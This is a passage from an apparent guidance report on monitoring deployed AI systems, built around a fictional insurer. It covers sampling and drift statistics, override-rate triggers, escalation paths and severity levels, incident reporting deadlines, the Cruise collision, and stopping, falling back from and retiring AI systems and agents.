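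Suppose a new fault affects 1% of claims. A sample of 300 claims has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the insurer checks 10 claims a day, it needs 30 days to check 300. On average, it finds the first affected claim after 100 checks, or 10 days. The system handles about 333 claims a day, so by then the fault has affected about 33 claims.

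This assumes that the assessor recognises every error. If she catches only 60% of errors, the average wait grows to about 17 days, and the insurer needs about 500 claims for the same 95% chance. Even after 300 claims without an error, the insurer can only be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, and a rate just under that would still mean nearly 100 wrong decisions a month.

The assessor's opinion is also only a substitute for the final outcome. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for that outcome the "blind period" and puts it at months to years for insurance claims. An assessor who misreads a policy clause the same way the system does will approve the system's wrong refusals, and the insurer may not find out until an ombudsman rules on one.

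### Drift in inputs and outputs

Drift statistics compare recent claims or recommendations with those from an earlier period. They need no assessor, so an alert can arrive within hours or days. The fictional insurer might learn that refusals have jumped from 20% to 28% of claims, or that twice as many claims mention hail.

After a hailstorm, both figures may change even though the system is working properly. Solozobov warns that alarms about harmless changes erode trust in the monitoring and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

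Drift statistics can also miss serious failures. In concept drift, the right answer changes while the inputs may look the same. If the insurer extends its policies to cover slow water leaks, claims for leaks look the same as before, but the system keeps refusing them. Solozobov tested monitors on about 590,000 transactions with artificial drift. The monitors detected the drift whenever the inputs changed but missed it when only the right answer changed, which no monitor using only the inputs could have detected. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitored concept drift.

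*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result. The model's precision, meaning the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the input monitors reliably detected the fall. A monitor that used real outcomes detected it, but only once the outcomes arrived. The fictional insurer can avoid some of this delay without any statistics, because it knows in advance when its policy wording will change and can retest the system before each change takes effect.

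### Override rates

The insurer can count overrides on the same day and at almost no cost, but the count is hard to interpret. Overrides may rise because the system has got worse or because a storm has brought unusual claims, and they may fall because the developer has improved the model or because officers have stopped reading the files.

Overrides can be evidence of a fault that nobody has noticed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, where a technical glitch had produced some wrong risk scores. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66% of the marked calls, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. Even so, the glitch went unnoticed until some time after launch. The overall override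 rate would hardly have revealed it, because staff declined a third of marked calls anyway, and nobody could compare the two groups without already knowing which marks were wrong.

To interpret a fall in overrides, the insurer has to examine files where the officer agreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Suppose a senior assessor decides several hundred of these files again without seeing the system's recommendation. If she finds more errors than in the previous quarter, the officers are probably missing them, and if she finds fewer, the system has probably improved.

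Signs of activity are weaker evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. An officer may likewise spend 12 minutes on a file without checking the relevant page.

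### Complaints and appeals

Complaints usually arrive weeks after the decision, and most people never make one. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), American health insurers selling through the federal marketplace refused about 85 million claims for in-network care in 2024, and patients appealed roughly 263,000 of them, or 0.3%. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals.

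At that rate, the 300 wrong roof refusals would lead to about one appeal a month, instead of the 30 in the earlier example. However, homeowners with a damaged roof probably appeal more often than patients with a small bill. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that some people may fear objecting will count against them.

Insurers also overlook complaints that people do make. *Cause for complaint* (2024), a review of 11 general insurers by Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, found that they had failed to identify one in six complaints. According to Insurance News' *ASIC finds flaws in complaints management culture*, the insurers identified 85 systemic issues in more than 1.4 million complaints, while the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an external ombudsman, found 11 in about 16,000, a rate about 11 times as high. Some of that gap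 is expected, because disputes that reach an ombudsman tend to be more serious.

Insurance News reported that AFCA has since criticised financial firms for continuing to treat complaints case by case. AFCA's themes for the second half of 2025 included automation failures, according to Bright Law's *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights*. The fictional insurer could record the type of damage and the system's recommendation with every complaint, so that an analyst can count similar complaints together.

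### Staff concerns, near misses and supplier notices

Staff can notice a fault within hours, for example when an officer sees three strange roof refusals in one morning. But she may say nothing if she worries about looking slow.

A near miss is an error that somebody catches before it does harm. If an officer stops a refusal of emergency accommodation an hour before the letter goes out, the insurer gets a warning that severe harm was possible. But once she has corrected the file, the near miss looks like any other override. The insurer could add a box to the override screen for errors that would have caused serious harm, although the count would still miss errors that nobody catches.

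A supplier can warn the insurer about a fault that another customer found, perhaps before it affects any of the insurer's claims. The delay depends on how quickly the supplier investigates and how willing it is to tell customers. The supplier also knows little about the insurer's policies, so it may not realise that an update matters. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where participants described poor access to information and trouble keeping up with rapid releases from vendors. The fictional insurer's contract could require notice of every model change. The insurer could also run the same closed claims through the system each week to detect unannounced changes.

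### What Statement 38 requires

Most of these signals appear in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of the AI technical standard that its addendum on agents extended. Agencies must test a system periodically after deployment, have a clear framework for managing problems, and make sure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. They must also monitor:

- performance and drift, using metrics defined in advance
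- reliability, and the health of the system and its infrastructure
- safety and security
- how well people and the system work together
- unintended consequences
- transparency and explainability
- costs
- compliance.

The notes below each criterion are mostly optional, but some very useful ones suggest interviewing staff and watching them use the system, offering anonymous feedback channels, and checking whether some groups are not using the system at all. The last check would catch a failure that the other signals would miss. If the fictional insurer moved its claim forms to a chatbot and some older customers gave up trying to claim, there would be no claims from them to sample, no overrides and probably no complaints.

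Agencies "must" monitor all this, but under Statement 37 of the *Australian Government AI technical standard* they "should", rather than "must", define alert thresholds, severity levels, and whom to alert and how. Another part of the standard requires a process for handling incidents, but an agency could apparently meet every mandatory criterion without setting a threshold that triggers that process.

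### Turning a signal into a trigger

A trigger needs a threshold, a time window, a named recipient and a required action. An instruction such as "keep an eye on the override rate" specifies none of these. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Naveed and colleagues found 30 sources that reported organisational or skill gaps in monitoring, such as unclear responsibilities, and they list who owns escalation as an open problem.

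The threshold should lie outside ordinary variation. Suppose the fictional insurer's officers review 1,000 claims a week and normally override 3% of them. If overrides are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points.

Three standard deviations are about 1.6 points, so a rate above about 4.6%, or more than 46 overrides, is outside ordinary variation. The insurer also needs a trigger at the lower limit of about 1.4%, because fewer than 14 overrides may mean that officers have stopped reading.

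The insurer might start with triggers like these. All the thresholds except the override limits are judgements that it should revise with experience.

| Signal | Threshold and window | Recipient | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked sample | Two errors with the same cause in 30 days | Head of claims, the same day | Search all recent refusals for that cause |
| Override rate | More than 46 or fewer than 14 per 1,000 reviews in a week | Claims quality manager, by noon on Monday | Read 30 files within two days and record the likely cause |
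| Complaints | Three about the same type of refusal in 14 days | Complaints manager, the same day | Have an assessor decide similar claims again |
| Supplier notice | Any change to the model | Manager of the AI system, before release | Run the test claims and compare the results |
| Severe harm | One event | Executive on call, within an hour | Decide whether to restrict or stop the system |

Each role should have a named person and a named deputy, because an alert sent to a shared inbox may reach nobody. The recipient also needs a way to escalate to more senior people any problem they cannot solve.

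### False alarms and missed alarms

With a limit of three standard deviations, the override rate would exceed the upper limit by chance about once in ten years. But if the true rate rose from 3% to 4%, the trigger would take about seven weeks on average to fire. A limit of two standard deviations, about 4.1%, would shorten this to about two weeks but cause one or two false alarms a year.

That trade-off may be worthwhile for one measure, but tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If the insurer tracked 20 measures and set limits of two standard deviations in both directions, it should expect nearly one false alarm a week. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the monitors tested 22 inputs at every step, and alerts went off by chance before any drift had begun. People who receive many false alarms tend to stop reading them, as coders did with permission prompts.

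A limit on the overall override rate also reacts slowly to a small fault. If the fault that affects 1% of claims appears and officers catch 60% of the cases, the override rate rises only to 3.6%. The trigger then takes about 24 weeks to fire on average, compared with 17 days for the random sample.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) notes that failures often occur in subgroups and stay invisible in overall metrics. Splitting the figures by type of claim can therefore help a great deal. If the 1,000 reviewed claims include 50 for roofs, and all ten faulty recommendations are among them, officers would override about seven roof claims a week instead of the usual one or two. The upper limit for a group of that size is about five, so the trigger would probably fire in the first week.

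Monitoring more subgroups also produces more false alarms, so the response should match the strength of the evidence. After a drift alert, reviewers could check a sample of 50 extra claims from the affected group and tell the head of claims only if they found errors.

### When one event is enough

Statistical triggers do not work for rare harms. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would occur about once a month at the fictional insurer, and a monthly sample of 300 claims would have only a 3% chance of including an affected one. For a 95% chance, the insurer would have to check about 30,000 claims, which is every claim for three months.

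The insurer can tolerate that delay for a small underpayment, but waiting for a second case would be indefensible if the fault led to an injury. The insurer should list in advance the events that require a call after a single report, such as an injury, a family left without shelter or a leak of medical records. It should also list any breach of a hard limit. For example, if the system must never refuse a claim involving an injury, one such refusal proves that the limit has failed.

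The technical standard defines an AI incident similarly. Harm to one person's health is enough, even if the system caused it indirectly. Staff should not have to prove that the AI was responsible before they call, because finding the cause can take weeks. Some calls will turn out to be about a typing error or a lost letter, but the insurer should accept these so that it hears about AI incidents early. Staff should also call about a near miss of the same severity, because the next officer to see such a claim may not catch the error.

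## Designing the escalation path for a critical failure

Suppose an officer at the fictional insurer discovers on a Saturday night that the system has refused emergency accommodation to a family whose house has flooded. She needs to know whom to call, and whoever answers needs the authority to act. An escalation path specifies both in advance, along with the time limits and what happens if nobody answers.

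### What counts as an AI incident

Many rules on AI incidents build on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could cause harm but has not.

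An AI system can cause harm indirectly. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the wrong treatment harms the patient. The Commission's test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the malfunction.

A wrongly refused insurance claim fits this definition awkwardly. The list of harms does not include losing money owed under a policy, but if the claimant cannot afford repairs and rain gets in, the refusal has indirectly damaged property. The fictional insurer could therefore treat every wrong refusal as an incident internally and let the lawyers decide which ones meet a legal definition.

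Most of these incidents will be small. Four features can make one critical:

- **Severity:** how badly it hurts the people affected.
- **Spread:** how many people it affects, including those nobody has identified yet.
- **Reversibility:** whether the insurer can still put things right.
- **Speed:** how many more people it will affect in the next hour or day.

The insurer should give an incident the highest level that any one of these features justifies. If it averaged them, a refusal that led to a death would look moderate, because it affected only one person and was not spreading.

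### Four severity levels

*Statement 39* of the Digital Transformation Agency's AI technical standard requires Australian government agencies to give each incident a severity level and deal with it promptly. They must also keep detailed logs and have protocols for finding the root cause and preventing a repeat. But the statement sets no levels, time limits or roles, so agencies have to design those themselves, as do private insurers.

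The fictional insurer's path might look like this. Each level includes the steps of the levels below it.

| Level and example | Who hears, and how | Time to respond | Authority | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Minor:** one wrong refusal that is easy to correct | Team leader, through the claims system | One working day | Reverse the decision and record the cause | Claims quality manager takes the case |
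| **2. Significant:** several wrong refusals with the same cause | Head of claims, by phone, with a written report | Four working hours | Hold all similar refusals until a person has decided them | Deputy head of claims, then the executive on call |
| **3. Major:** severe harm to one person, or errors that multiply by the minute | Executive on call, by phone, once the officer on duty has stopped the affected function | 15 minutes | Keep the system stopped, call in the supplier and pay for emergency help | Deputy after 15 minutes, chief executive after 30 |
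| **4. Critical:** systematic unlawful refusals | Chief executive, chief risk officer and head of legal, on one call | 15 minutes | Withdraw the system, notify regulators and reopen past claims | Deputies after 15 minutes, chair of the board after 30 |

The levels use different channels because an email sent on Saturday night may sit unread until Monday. That delay is acceptable for a small underpayment but not for a family without shelter.

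An incident can move through the levels as people learn more. Suppose an assessor finds two wrong roof refusals with the same cause, which meets the trigger set earlier for the checked sample. This is a level 2 incident, so the head of claims holds all new roof refusals and has an analyst search the old ones. If the analyst finds that the insurer refused 300 valid claims, the incident goes to level 4 the same afternoon. Because the hold is already in place, no more roof refusal letters go out while the executives are briefed.

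Guidance on cyberattacks offers a more developed model. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards body NIST, recommends ranking incidents by factors such as their effect on operations and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them first come, first served. It also distinguishes escalation, which usually means adding resources or changing time frames, from elevation, which means involving more senior managers. An incident can need one without the other. For example, reopening 300 claims calls for escalation because it takes more assessors, while deciding to tell a regulator calls for elevation because it takes an executive.

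However, their examples of incidents all involve an attacker. A deployer that reuses its cybersecurity plan unchanged may have no instructions for a system that refuses valid claims even though it is working normally and nobody has attacked it. The deployer should add such failures to the plan by name.

### How delay adds to the harm

The number of actions a faulty system takes before someone stops it is

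exposure = rate of action × (time to detect + time to reach someone with authority + time to stop).

Suppose that after a storm the fictional insurer's system works through a backlog of small claims and makes 600 automated payments an hour. A fault starts sending money to the wrong accounts. The operator on duty notices after 10 minutes and needs another 45 to reach a manager authorised to stop the payments. Stopping them takes 5 more minutes. The system makes 600 payments in those 60 minutes.

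If the operator herself has the authority, she might need only 5 minutes to check the evidence and decide. The total then falls to 20 minutes and 200 payments, without new technology or faster detection. The original 45 minutes is plausible, since three unanswered calls with a limit of 15 minutes each would take that long.

The formula counts every action, including the correct ones. If the fault affects a fifth of payments and the average payment is $300, the 400 payments she prevents include 80 wrong ones, worth $24,000. If she stops the system for an hour because of a false alarm, 600 people receive a small payment an hour late.

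Faster calls make much less difference to slow failures. The 300 wrong roof refusals a month are about ten a day. If an assessor checks ten claims a day and catches 60% of errors, she takes five to six days on average to find the first error, by which time the system has wrongly refused about 56 claims. Saving 40 minutes on the phone would prevent less than one wrong refusal. For failures of this kind, the insurer gains more by checking more claims than by improving the on-call roster.

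### Rules that keep the path working

The person on duty should be able to stop the system without asking permission. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended. Nelson and colleagues want the incident policy to specify which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, although they note that senior leaders may keep the decision for critical services. The fictional insurer can address both concerns by letting the officer on duty stop the system and requiring an executive to approve the restart, so that a mistaken stop lasts only until the executive has reviewed it.

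Formal authority to stop the system will not help if staff are afraid to use it. An officer who expects an awkward meeting after a false alarm may wait for more evidence while the payments continue. The insurer should say in writing that nobody will be penalised for stopping the system in good faith, and managers should visibly keep to this after the first false alarm.

When someone does not respond in time, the problem should go to the next person automatically, which a paging tool can do. Otherwise the officer who raised it has to decide whether her manager is busy, asleep or ignoring her, and a junior employee will usually give a manager the benefit of the doubt. The recipient should also have to confirm that they are taking on the problem, because a message can reach a phone without anyone reading it.

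Each deputy needs the same authority, passwords and training as the person they cover for. If each person answers within the time limit 80% of the time, one call in five to a single contact will go unanswered in time. Adding a deputy reduces this to one in 25, and adding a third contact reduces it to fewer than one in 100. This assumes their absences are unrelated, so the executive on call and the deputy should not attend the same conference or depend on the same phone network.

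Staff should be able to escalate a concern without going through their manager. The head of claims may have chosen the system, or may have a savings target that depends on it, and could sincerely believe that an officer's concerns are exaggerated. Staff warnings also failed to stop Robodebt, the Australian Government's unlawful automated debt scheme. The fictional insurer could let any officer phone the on-call executive directly, and send the risk team its own copy of each report from level 2 upwards. Some of these calls will disturb an executive unnecessarily, but that seems better than letting one manager decide whether a concern leaves the claims department.

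Finally, the insurer should rehearse the path. Nelson and colleagues recommend testing procedures periodically and using them to train new staff. An unannounced call on a Saturday night can show that the executive's phone number is out of date. The call also measures how long it takes to reach someone with authority, which the insurer would otherwise have to guess in the exposure formula.

Australia's financial regulators now expect boards to settle escalation authority and shutdown rights before a crisis. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* (2026) describes a joint paper of 27 August by ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation funds. The regulators are mainly concerned about cyberattacks that AI has made faster, and they regard it as "a priority gap" if people would first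 debate key decisions during an incident.

### Putting one person in charge

Once several people have joined the call, they need a leader. Software companies use incident command, a system borrowed from the fire services. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's version, in which an incident commander assigns the work and keeps track of the whole incident, an operations lead handles the repairs, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Only the operations team changes the system, so that engineers don't undo each other's work. When a commander hands over, the successor must explicitly accept the role.

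The commander does not have to be the most senior person present. At the fictional insurer, the manager of the AI system could lead the response while the chief executive makes the decisions that require an executive, such as withdrawing the system. If the commander also had to search the old claims, nobody would notice that the supplier had not called back.

Nelson and colleagues suggest considering a lead for each incident and recommend tracking each incident's status, next steps and the expected time for each action. They also recommend regularly updating senior leaders about major incidents. A short update every 30 minutes would give the insurer's executives less reason to phone the engineers.

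### Telling the supplier and the people affected

The supplier may be the only one who can find the fault, and its other customers may have the same fault. But according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, APRA's review of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees found that contracts with AI suppliers often lacked protections on incident reporting and model changes. The fictional insurer's contract should include an emergency number that is answered at night, a response time and a duty to preserve logs.

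A quick repair can destroy evidence. If the supplier replaces the model on Saturday night, nobody may be able to reproduce the refusals on Monday. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider may not alter a system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An insurer outside the EU could similarly ask the supplier to stop the system and save a copy before changing anything.

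In its draft guidance, the European Commission also applies the rule on silence to suppliers. It expects a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties, including reporting to the authorities, pass to the deployer.

The insurer needs to tell affected people early enough for them to protect themselves. It needs to phone the family without accommodation that night. Within days, it could tell the 300 roof claimants that it is reviewing its refusals, that they need not appeal, and that it will pay for urgent work to keep the rain out. If it waits until it can explain the cause, some may already have borrowed money for repairs. Lawyers may worry that an early message admits liability, but the insurer can truthfully say that it is checking its decisions without saying who was at fault.

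### Reporting deadlines

Several laws and standards set time limits for reporting incidents to authorities. They bind different organisations, and some apply to events that have little to do with a wrong AI decision.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS 230, APRA's standard on operational risk | Banks, insurers and superannuation trustees that APRA regulates | An operational incident likely to have a material effect on finances or critical operations | 72 hours |
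| | | A disruption to a critical operation beyond the limit the company has set | 24 hours |
| CPS 234, APRA's standard on information security | The same companies | A material information security incident | 72 hours |
| | | A material security weakness they cannot fix in good time | 10 business days |
| Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act | A data breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after an assessment that should take no more than 30 days |
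| Article 73, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |
| | | A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
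| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The limits for Article 73 come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two American laws. Article 73 probably has no practical effect yet. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone it, but it covers only high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

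Most of these rules would not cover the fictional insurer's 300 roof refusals. The insurer does not develop frontier models, so the American laws could bind only the company that built the underlying model. No data has leaked and nobody has breached security, which rules out the data breach scheme and CPS 234. CPS 230 would apply only if the effect was material. The insurer is more likely to have a duty under Australia's Corporations Act, which requires financial services companies to report significant breaches to ASIC within 30 days.

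Stopping the system can create a duty to report. CPS 230 treats claims processing as a critical operation for insurers. If the fictional insurer stops its system and staff cannot keep up, the backlog may exceed the insurer's own limit for disruption, and it would then have 24 hours to tell APRA. This duty is no reason to keep a faulty system running. The communications lead should have the deadlines on a single page so that the officer on duty does not have to remember them.

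Most of these reporting periods start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, which may be well before its executives do. If an insurer's claims officer recognises a reportable incident on Monday and the head of legal hears on Thursday, a 72-hour limit may already have expired. Whether an officer's knowledge counts as the company's depends on the law, so it is safer for the insurer to count from her first report. The insurer does not need a complete explanation by the deadline. Article 73, for instance, allows an incomplete initial report followed by a full one.

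### The Cruise collision

A company can escalate a failure quickly internally and still fail to tell its regulators the most important fact. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing with a California regulator.

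Cruise alerted staff across the country within 20 minutes. By 11:30 p.m., two hours after the collision, it had raised the accident to its highest severity level, and more than 200 people passed through an online "war room" that night and the next day. The full video from the car was available at 2:14 a.m., but nobody knew because the system notified staff only after it had processed all the car's other data, at 6:28 a.m. Meanwhile, an engineering director worked out from technical data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 employees.

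More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met regulators later that morning. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue". Yet what each authority learned in its meeting depended partly on an employee's home internet connection. Six employees met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, played the video and waited for questions. The connection kept failing, so the regulators did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the video to NHTSA that afternoon. City officials saw it without technical problems at 3:30 p.m., immediately asked why the car had moved again, and got an answer.

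Cruise had no such excuse for omitting the dragging from its written reports. NHTSA required the company to describe, within one day, what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. He sent the draft for approval to colleagues, at least two of whom knew that the car had moved again. They changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

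A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly the pedestrian's condition. One replied "unfortunately no", referring only to her condition, and the paralegal reported that there were no updates. Cruise's procedure required him to get approval before adding new information, but he could decide on his own that there was none. The third report, which followed General Motors' intervention, was the first to mention the dragging.

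By then the people who might have noticed the omission had stopped meeting, as Cruise had closed the war room on the evening after the collision. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at the last crisis meeting asked whether the regulators knew about the dragging. Staff suggested a smaller group to keep following the accident, but Cruise never set one up. Cruise had a written plan for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said colleagues had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". A rehearsal might have revealed that problem earlier.

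The engineers and safety staff had also asked on 3 October whether to take the taxis off the road until they could fix the software. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data did not justify doing so. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

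Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm worked for both Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, some of whom disputed what Cruise's employees remembered. Smith (2024) also points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. The evidence for the omission from the first two written reports, however, does not depend on anyone's memory.

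The fictional insurer could guard against the same failure by keeping one dated list of known facts during an incident. Before any report leaves the company, the communications lead would check it against the list, and a second person would approve it even if it contained nothing new. If the report left out a fact about harm to a claimant, the lead would have to write down why.

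## Stopping the system, falling back and restarting

The officer on duty at the fictional insurer can stop all or part of the system. A partial stop keeps the service running for more claimants, but it protects people only if she knows where the fault is.

### Five ways to stop

If the fault affects only roof claims, the insurer can block the system from handling them, send them to staff and let the system continue processing other claims, such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles. This works when someone has correctly identified which claims the fault affects. If the system actually misjudges all storm damage, it will keep misjudging claims for fences and carports even after the insurer blocks roof claims, so an assessor should check a sample of similar claims the same day.

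When it is unclear which cases a fault affects and the harm is moderate, the insurer can go back to having a person approve every case. But officers may keep following bad advice. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants with AI help made good final decisions about 70% of the time. That fell to 21% just after the AI's quality dropped, and rose to 33% a few trials later. Their own first answers hardly changed, so the bad advice probably caused the fall. The insurer should therefore hide the recommendations until somebody has repaired the system.

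Returning to an earlier version is useful when an update introduced the fault. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard, government agencies should be able to return to the last stable version. Software can do this automatically for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, while a person decides how to handle other failures. A rollback would not help with a roof fault that the system has had since launch, and an old version may not reflect this year's policy wording.

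The insurer can also withdraw the system's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use other software). This is the right response when a system takes actions it shouldn't, or when an attacker may be controlling it. Without access to the payment software, the system cannot pay anyone, even if its stop button has failed.

A full shutdown is right when the harm is severe and nobody knows the cause, or when a narrower measure has failed. If the officer is unsure how much to stop, she should usually choose the broader stop and restore functions as she learns more, unless the stop itself would hurt people.

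### When stopping does harm

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on industrial plants and flight decks, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot safely be shut down in the air, because someone or something has to keep it flying.

Most insurance claimants lose little if the claims system pauses for an afternoon, but those who need emergency accommodation cannot wait. If the fault is in the refusals, the insurer can hold those and let the system keep making small emergency payments. Fertility clinics have less time to wait because the timing of an injection or embryo transfer affects the treatment. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends that clinics using cloud-based AI document a manual procedure for outages and get service guarantees in their contracts.

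Outages also stop systems without anyone deciding to. *AIDA* (2026) counts 709 disruptions at 17 AI suppliers over about 21 months, or just over one a day. During OpenAI's outages, developers on the Ethereum blockchain released about a third fewer new trading programs, while existing programs traded as usual. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which found no significant overall change in programmers' output. The two studies measured different work, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that dependence on AI has grown. A deployer can learn more about its own dependence from records of how many cases its staff completed during the last outage.

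### Practice 6.2 of the Guidance for AI Adoption

Under practice 6.2 of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's voluntary guidance, which covers shutdown, organisations should first define why they might have to terminate a system and at what point someone should intervene. The fictional insurer might decide to withdraw its system if more than 3% of sampled refusals are wrong, or if it refuses a single injury claim. It should write down these criteria before launch, because a manager whose budget depends on the system will later be inclined to delay withdrawing it.

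Organisations should also choose the most appropriate person to oversee the intervention and the decommissioning. At the insurer, this person need not be the officer who orders the stop. The overseer has to manage the weeks after the stop, including the backlog and the supplier.

The third task is to assess how a shutdown would affect users and connected systems. For example, the insurer's finance department may use the system's cost estimates to decide how much money to set aside for claims. If the estimates stop, the department's forecasts will be wrong even though its own software works. The organisation should then plan how to limit the disruption, how to extract its data and which records to keep. It also needs a process for telling staff, customers and suppliers about the shutdown, and a way for them to raise concerns and get help.

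Finally, organisations should maintain alternative pathways for critical functions so work can continue when the AI system is offline. The Centre does not specify how many cases a pathway must handle or how soon it must be ready. A written procedure alone could arguably qualify, although Australia's prudential regulator expects insurers to have a credible fallback. The technical standard places a firmer duty on government agencies, which must plan to keep critical systems running during disruptions. The Digital Transformation Agency says this requirement includes testing the plans.

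### Stopping and retiring agents

An insurer's AI agent may be halfway through a claim when someone stops it. It may have booked an inspection but not told the claimant, or set a timer that will close the claim in 14 days. The insurer needs a list of the claims that were unfinished when the agent was stopped, and a person to go through it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents requires agencies to map kill switches to operational controls. The insurer could do this on one page that lists which switch stops payments, which stops letters, and who takes over each task. The same criterion covers fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks, which agencies must be able to audit. Another criterion calls for a separate identity for each agent. If three agents share a password, nobody can cut off the faulty one without cutting off the other two.

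The DTA says these controls are meant to halt agents quickly, contain harm and restore "the last known safe state". Restoring a database is realistic, but an insurer cannot undo a letter that a claimant has already read and would have to send a second one.

Switching off an agent is not enough to retire it, because if its credentials still work, it may act again or an attacker may use its access. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must shut down the agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or reuse its tools and logs. They must also keep compliance records for audits, so they should copy the logs before clearing them.

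### How many claims the staff can take over

Without the system, the fictional insurer's officers must sort the documents and estimate repair costs themselves. If this takes 20 minutes per claim, compared with the 15 assumed for a review, 10,000 claims a month take about 3,300 staff hours. If each officer has 130 hours a month for claims, the insurer needs about 26 officers.

Suppose the insurer has come to trust the system and now reviews only the 2,000 refusals. This takes 500 hours a month, so the insurer has let its team shrink from 30 officers to five, who have 650 hours between them. If the system stops, they can decide 1,950 claims a month, and about 8,000 people wait.

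The insurer therefore has to rank claims by urgency:

| Type of claim | Claims a month | Hours needed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, or a home that is unsafe to live in | 300 | 100 | An officer decides the same day |
| Damage that is getting worse, such as an open roof | 1,200 | 400 | An officer decides within two days |
| Under $500, with a receipt | 4,000 | None at first | Ordinary software pays under a fixed rule, and staff check a sample later |
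| Everything else | 4,500 | 1,500 | Officers use their remaining 150 hours to decide 450 claims, and 4,050 wait |

The five officers can handle all the urgent claims, so the insurer has a fallback for its critical functions but not for its whole service. Clearing the last row would take about ten more officers. The insurer could train staff from other departments or contract an outside claims firm, but after a large storm its competitors will want help from the same firms.

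Ranking the claims at one minute each would also take 167 hours, a quarter of the team's monthly hours. It is quicker to ask claimants on the form whether their home is safe and whether water is still coming in, and sort the claims by their answers. The insurer shouldn't sort them with the AI system it has just stopped.

### Skill loss and sudden handover

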